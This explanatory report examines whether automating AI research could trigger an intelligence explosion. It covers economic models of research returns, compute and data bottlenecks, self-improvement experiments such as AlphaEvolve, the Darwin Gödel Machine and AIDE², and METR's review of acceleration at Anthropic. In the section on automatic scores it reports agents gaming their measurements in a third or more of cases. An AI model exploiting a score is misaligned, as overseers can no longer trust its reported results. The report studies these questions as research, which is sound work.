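A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if adding researchers made each of them more productive. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r of about 1.4, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17. Two models with the same r can give quite different dates because r, the ratio of λ to β, determines whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

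The estimates may be too high because AI companies were using more and more computing throughout the period. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra computing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind, and r would be lower.

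Other problems point in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers, although a huge number of mediocre researchers may never match one genius. The records track the cost of training a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running one, and this mismatch could make estimates of r too high or too low. Economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at many times that speed.

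### Computing, data and time

In the simple model, fully automated research needs only AI researchers. Real AI research also needs chips to test ideas on, data to train on and time for training to finish.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Whether the need for computing would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, found that a software-driven explosion fails if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

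If a reliable test takes a hundredth of the computing of a final run, and a company uses nine times as much computing for tests as for final runs, it can run 900 tests per final run, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they increase the effective computing for tests and final runs by the same factor. AI systems doing the research could still choose the 900 tests more wisely than people do, but beyond some point additional researchers would have no computing to test their ideas.

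Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and they might learn to do it better. But small tests can mislead, as the transformer shows. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. This uncertainty matters as much as the uncertainty about r, because a high r makes little difference if the number of tests is fixed.

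A shortage of computing for the final training runs could also end an explosion. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computing and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They point out that this dependence may look stronger in past data than it really is, because companies expected to have more computing every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without it.

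Chan and colleagues cite forecasts that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text with AI systems' own attempts at problems, which a computer can check. The same approach suits AI research, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. In biology, by contrast, the feedback may have to come from slow, expensive laboratory work.

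Chan and colleagues suggest getting around the delay of three months or more for each training run by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training efficient enough to reach a given level of capability sooner. They know of no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. A fixed delay of three months would prevent infinite growth, as Ord's argument shows, but it would still allow four rounds of improvement a year. If each round made software ten times better, it would be 10,000 times better after a year.

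### When AI can do only part of the research

The equation also treats any large enough group of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli remarks that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the single quantity R with a list of research tasks, all of which a project needs. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on the tasks it can do.

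The range of tasks AI can do sets an upper limit on research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, while all the human researchers work on the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task can never make up for too little on another, Thorstad's tenfold limit applies. If extra work can partly compensate, to the degree Tadepalli assumes in his main calculation, the limit is about 370-fold. The limit rises as AI learns more tasks, but if it rises too slowly, people become the bottleneck.

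Efficiency is the other limit. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the company must spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires both the range of tasks AI can do and the work done per chip to increase fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. It does not require full automation, because the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

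Each quantity has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07. He divides the yearly growth rate of the work obtained from a given amount of computing, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. These logarithmic rates correspond to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 each year. His estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

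Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the input ranges to cover the evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle, as it was the lower of the two in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

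The capability figure is less reliable than its size suggests. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but a system that can complete a forty-hour programming job may fail at a two-hour decision about which project to abandon. If such judgment improves more slowly than the time horizon, capability could be the obstacle after all. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and it counts superhuman judgment about research only as extra efficiency on tasks that people can already do.

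Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They distinguish full automation from "automatability", where AI can match human researchers at equal cost but companies may still employ people, perhaps because of regulation or slow adoption. They also point out that full automation would not guarantee an explosion, as in the example with r at 0.8, where AI does all of the research and progress still slows.

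Their test follows an improvement in algorithms once around the loop, through AI capability and research effort and back to algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, they assume that tripling efficiency again requires tripling research effort again. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, which they calculate would take about 15% more research productivity per point.

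Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has recently supplied about 9%. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Passing the threshold over those 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The estimate also predates the acceleration inside one company that METR reported in November 2026. A faster pace would not by itself show that the loop sustains itself, since AI can speed up research even when r is below 1.

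An acceleration might also be partial. AI may be much better at some kinds of improvement than at others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". If two steps of a process cost the same and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half before the spurt ends. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in most jobs. Because the loop needs only the narrow abilities, software progress could accelerate for some time while AI improved only slowly at messy work that is hard to check.

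Ord also argues that METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite without the AI being infinitely intelligent, because an infinite horizon would only mean that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the abilities that grow fastest are the ones that shorten the next round of research.

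### Loops through chip design and production

These models mostly hold the number and quality of chips fixed because software improvements can feed back much sooner. According to Ord, the fastest loop takes seconds. In this loop, an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the program that gives an AI model instructions and tools. He expects the gains to run out quickly because the AI model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months to feed back, a new chip design many months, a new chip factory years, and a replacement for the most advanced machines that print circuits onto chips perhaps decades.

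If r for software is well above 1, most of these hardware loops are too slow to matter much at first. In the example with r at 1.5, the pace of progress rises tenfold in 2.7 years, which leaves little time to plan, build and equip a factory. Hardware matters much more when software alone can't keep progress accelerating.

In the example with r at 0.8, suppose AI does all the research and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the research gets a constant share of those chips, effort equals the number of chips multiplied by A, and the pace of progress rises, whereas it falls with fixed hardware. The pace doubles in just under two years and levels off at a little over four times the starting rate. This assumes AI has no part in making the chips. If it also sped up their design or production, the final pace would rise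 in proportion to the growth rate of the chip stock. The fixed-hardware condition, r above 1, is therefore a test for an explosion through software alone, and progress could speed up considerably without meeting it.

In a full hardware loop, AI would also improve the chips it runs on. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software and hardware research together. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automation could set off an explosion even while some tasks remained hard to automate, if it advanced fast enough in both fields. The result shows only what is possible in principle, because there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

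Revenue creates another loop. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that a strong enough version of this loop could accelerate progress even if AI did no research. The loop already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still supply most of their budgets. The effect on the wider economy is much weaker so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. If that does not change, the economy may grow too slowly to keep paying for the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips.

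## Experiments in which AI does AI research

Economists can calculate how quickly AI research would accelerate for a given r, but their estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all of that research. In a more direct test, researchers give an AI system an AI research problem, measure its results and, ideally, compare them with people's results on the same problem. AI systems have done best in these experiments when a computer could check the answer.

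### Improving code against a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs through a process resembling natural selection. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores each new version. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, and the higher-scoring versions go into the models' next prompts. According to the white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dates from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

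Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the AlphaEvolve system made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1%. If each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. The company also said that AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. These are the company's own figures, and it did not publish a controlled comparison with engineers.

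The Gemini models stay the same during a search, and people still have to decide what to search for. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

A year after announcing the system, Google DeepMind described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company reported no further cut in Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the original 1% cut was the first of several or just the easiest gain.

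The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to the AI agent's own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. The search starts with a simple coding agent, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent studies records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later rounds can build on any version in it, including weaker ones.

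After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best. The language model and the procedure for choosing which versions to build on stayed fixed. The final agent roughly equalled the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench but did not match the best commercial ones.

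The new code also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. But some of the measured progress was probably luck in choosing the winner. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot exercises that Zhang and colleagues used during the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full set. They left open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

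Another weakness is that an agent with a good coding score may not produce good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved from coding agents to agents that do AI research. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent and grades each new version on machine learning and programming tasks. Every version gets the same budget, so it can't get a better grade by spending more. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company that built AIDE², had developed their own research agent over two years, and it scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used to select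 rewrites, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

The underlying models again stayed fixed. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements became less frequent after the first two but continued. One repeat run kept only two rewrites, and another kept only four. On two of the four outside benchmarks, the agent from step 47 did better than the one from step 85, which suggests some of the later progress was specific to the tasks used for grading.

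### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic has asked successive models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The increase is strong evidence that models have become much better at such work, but it doesn't mean that they can make frontier training 52 times cheaper. A gain that large is possible only if the starting code is far from optimal. Google's engineers had already optimized the training code for Gemini, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

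Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a much larger task in *RSI Arena*. They gave ten AI agents a base model from the chip company NVIDIA, which could continue a text but had not learned to act as an assistant. Each agent had six days and up to 1,000 hours of processor time to turn the model into an assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit, without help from people.

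All ten produced working assistants. The best, trained by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people slightly preferred NVIDIA's answers, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of the time. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers, the two assistants were level.

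This is an impressive result for six days of unsupervised work, but the agents used established methods. All ten trained their models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then used a standard method for teaching a model which answers people prefer. NVIDIA's model also had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the agents' models were not compared with it at its best. The experiment shows that AI can carry out an established kind of AI development from start to finish, but it gives little evidence that AI can invent a better kind.

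Some systems have improved on established methods for narrower problems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues report that automated researchers have produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Such predictions can help a company that can test only a few ideas choose which ones to test.

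The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI, covers the whole research process, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. In 2025, one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. Sakana AI had submitted three, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do. Chan and colleagues call the result an early proof of concept.

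Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used more demanding judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases is a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question, but they probably knew better than a workshop reviewer what a good answer required.

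### Why an automatic score favours AI

An automatic score can make an unreliable researcher productive, as long as each attempt takes little time and compute. Only about 7% of AIDE²'s rewrites were good enough to keep. At that rate, 40 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one improvement, and the score identifies it. Without a score, someone choosing a rewrite at random would pick an improvement only about 7% of the time.

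This advantage depends on the score measuring the right thing. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small programs for AI chips, then tested whether the speedups held up in real training runs. The original agent had exploited the measurement in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the one that people had built. The decline is encouraging because the grade did not reward agents for avoiding such exploits, but about a third of the final agent's apparent successes were still misleading.

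An agent can also improve a model's score without discovering anything about how models learn, for example by collecting more data or adjusting a few settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to exclude such improvements. Agents have four hours to rewrite the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A hidden evaluator then uses the new algorithm to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result. A better algorithm matters more for an intelligence explosion than a better dataset for one task, because every later training run can use the algorithm.

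Choosing a research question is harder to test because it may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking, and experts often disagree in the meantime. Each judgment also takes expert time, so a study like that of Kirgis and colleagues would be hard to expand from two cases to two thousand.

Larger groups of ordinary judges have their own biases. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of the comparisons in which people chose a winner. The model with the best score on a mathematics competition ranked eighth out of ten in the human ratings.

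In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's self-improvement changes when it has to make more of the choices itself. They had Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, try to improve its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and scaffold. It initially solved 12.4% of a set of practical computing tasks. Its score rose to 18.0% when it was given that set as its target and regular scores as feedback, and to 14.6% when it was told only to get better at using tools. Its score fell to 9.0% when it had to choose its own goal.

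That pattern did not hold for factual questions. The system started at 82.0% and rose to 88.0% when given only the general goal of improving its knowledge, but it improved less or not at all when the test was its target. When it chose its own goal, it fell to 77.2%. Qu and colleagues report a single run for each condition, so chance could explain some of these differences. At most, the experiment suggests that a precise target often helps.

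AI that scores well may not be useful in everyday work either. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the trial tested tools from early 2025. METR's follow-up, reported in 2026, pointed towards a speedup, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. By then, many programmers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI, so the tasks where it helped most were probably missing from the comparison. The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured speed still matters, because some recent estimates of AI's contribution to research rely on what engineers say about their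 own productivity.

### Whether an improved system is a better improver

The self-improvement loop closes only if the improved system does the next round of improving. Despite the title of the paper by Srikanth and colleagues, this did not happen in the main AIDE² run. Each successful rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the company's human-built agent did all the rewriting. The run is still useful because it shows that one research agent can improve another.

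Zhang and colleagues tested closure more directly by comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system continued to improve, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. However, the original agent was deliberately basic, which left plenty of room for later agents to surpass it at this task.

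Srikanth and colleagues then compared an improved agent with a stronger competitor, a human-built agent, in what they called an "ignition test". They ran the search six more times for 50 steps each, starting from the agent that AIDE² had produced by step 47. The improved agent did the rewriting in three runs and the human-built agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but they considered three runs of each kind too few to draw a conclusion.

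The main run, which also continued for about 50 steps after step 47, ended with a grade of 0.778. Searches with different improvers thus finished with nearly the same grade, which suggests they were approaching the limit of what new code could get out of a fixed model. Ord had predicted such a limit for loops that change only the scaffold.

The experiment by Qu and colleagues, published in November 2026, removes that restriction by letting the system retrain its own model as well. Each new version takes over the research as long as it runs properly, whether or not it scores better. In the run aimed at improving knowledge, the system changed its scaffold once and its model once, and its score on factual questions rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. This is a chain of self-improvement, though a very short one.

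It also came with a drop in the same system's score on difficult science questions, from 65.2% to 53.0%. Such a chain could stop itself if the abilities that get worse include those needed for research. The longest chain in the experiments without benchmark feedback had seven updates, all to the scaffold, and raised the number of practical computing tasks solved from 11 to 13 out of 89.

Qu and colleagues also had two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, try to improve the small one. On the knowledge goal, Sol raised the factual score by 4.6 points and Astra did not raise it at all, while the small model working on itself gained 6 points. This counts against the idea that a more capable improver reliably produces larger improvements, but the comparison was uneven. The stronger models worked for about 1.2 and 4.9 hours, against nearly 28 for the small model, and neither retrained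 it.

Huang and colleagues also gave each agent a second round of development, with three more days and the human votes on its first assistant. The agents remained the trainers, and the assistants they had trained never took over that role. In the ratings adjusted for style, eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's version. On the benchmarks, the median gain was only 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. One model became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The gains may be smaller because the easiest improvements come first, but the agents also had half as much time and left more than 40% of their processor hours unused.

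Small systems clearly pass the test of cycle time, because a new scaffold or a modest retraining takes only hours or days. Closure is partial. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper from the research organization RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The experiment by Qu and colleagues a month later is a small exception. Given no goal, their system chose what to improve and made one lasting change to its scaffold, which raised its science score by eight points and lowered its factual score by almost five.

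No published experiment has shown a long chain in which each generation is better than the last at producing the next. Two gains of three points on a factual quiz can't show whether progress is speeding up, because they measure how well the system answers questions, not how well it does research. To estimate the returns, someone would have to measure research ability over many generations and repeat the process often enough to rule out luck. Srikanth and colleagues found even a comparison of two improvers too expensive to settle.

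## What has been measured inside AI companies

Experiments on self-improvement have followed small systems for only a few rounds. AI companies train new frontier models every few months and record how well each model performs, how much computing it used and which researchers contributed. Those records could show whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. But until late 2026, outsiders knew little beyond what the companies chose to publish.

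METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. In a summary that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

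### Access and redactions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could use in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training in many areas, staff numbers, amounts of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff that excluded the most sensitive topics, and met often with two Anthropic researchers who study the acceleration of AI R&D. Anthropic refused a few data requests, and METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow.

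In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on material Anthropic had cut.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the cuts leave the public little to examine beyond the benchmark results.

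Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### The benchmark index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This allows comparison between models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link the tests. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

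Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points to the index, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in the underlying technology. Doubling the slope squares the yearly growth factor. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now grow a hundredfold a year.

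METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that almost every version gave a similar result. The data included three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October. These models account for the difference between METR's figure and the 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5.

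The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described in April 2026, came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Of the past year's 1.9 years of progress, roughly half a year would then have come from the jump and 1.4 years from the continuing pace. Only the 1.4 years would recur next year, unless Anthropic made another large increase in the size of its training run.

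Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which Mythos was a single step and the pace was the same before and after it. They don't rule out Ord's version, which includes some lasting acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic had left in. METR says the missing evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason to think METR did not simply overinterpret a chart, but outsiders still have no way to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

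Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in April that Mythos broke Anthropic's trend without accelerating the field, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and Mythos only moved narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, answered that Claude should be compared with Claude, since any flaw in how the index measures earlier Claude models would also affect Mythos. He is right about how to measure Anthropic's pace, but Naam's point still matters for explaining it, because a company that is behind can adopt ideas its rivals have already proved.

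METR acknowledges that the acceleration looks smaller when it compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who modeled efficiency and capability separately, checked the result against public data. Rodriguez says Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

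The combined revenue of frontier AI companies has been growing faster largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total, rather than because growth sped up across the industry. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

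### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the index to rise faster, although Anthropic used more and more compute throughout the period. Steady growth in compute would add about the same number of points to the index each year. For that rate to increase, compute would have to start growing faster, and METR, which had the company's figures, says that this does not explain the change. This doesn't entirely answer Ord, because METR's conclusion covers training compute as a whole, and a company can put a larger share of a steadily growing supply into one very large model.

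New methods from human researchers can also speed up progress across the field. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these models appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't easily explain a change a year later.

Something similar probably happened at Anthropic. In April, after interviewing the people who had made the advances, the company said it could confidently attribute the identifiable gains in Mythos to human research. It kept the details secret but gave outside reviewers more information. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain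 why it has lasted. If so, AI was not the main cause when the curve first became steeper.

The 80% estimate is for October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share were the same, this multiplier would be about 1.2 if overall progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.1 if it were 3 times as fast.

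Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80%, but the rest is suggestive. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers in several parts of the company say that AI has greatly sped up their work. One told METR that the team was finding promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

Anthropic's own automation index is consistent with this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude had "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which makes them weaker evidence of how much those models can do. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, which may differ from how much that work matters. Staff told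 METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, and McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Why reports of a twelvefold gain are weak evidence

In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

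METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. If ten engineers each write code faster but all wait for the same cluster of chips to test it, the company's progress may hardly change. People may also estimate their gains by imagining doing all their current work without AI, including work they would never have thought worth doing by hand.

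METR has found problems with people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked participants about speed and value separately. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Looking back, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

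In May, METR also reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company assessed the danger from its models. METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It criticized the small sample and wording of a staff survey, and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. In November, METR likewise did not rely on staff surveys as proof of acceleration.

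### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. If she is right, the polls are harder to dismiss. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same chips. She assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms previously supplied two-thirds of the growth, they now have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they supplied half, three times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not be the only cause.

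Researchers also need computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiments matter about equally and combine in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment computing. If AI doesn't change the supply of experiment computing, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

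The equal weighting strongly affects the answer. With weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for experiments, the fourfold to ninefold range would shrink to between 2.7 and 4.8. With the weights reversed, it would run from 10 to 39.

The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though each lost experiment takes more labour to replace than the last. If experiments imposed a strict limit, no amount of AI labour could have doubled Anthropic's pace. If AI is the main cause of the speedup, METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the strictest version of the computing bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It doesn't show how much further this substitution could go.

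Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. In the past, hiring and growth in computing made up for this. When progress speeds up, companies use up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace.

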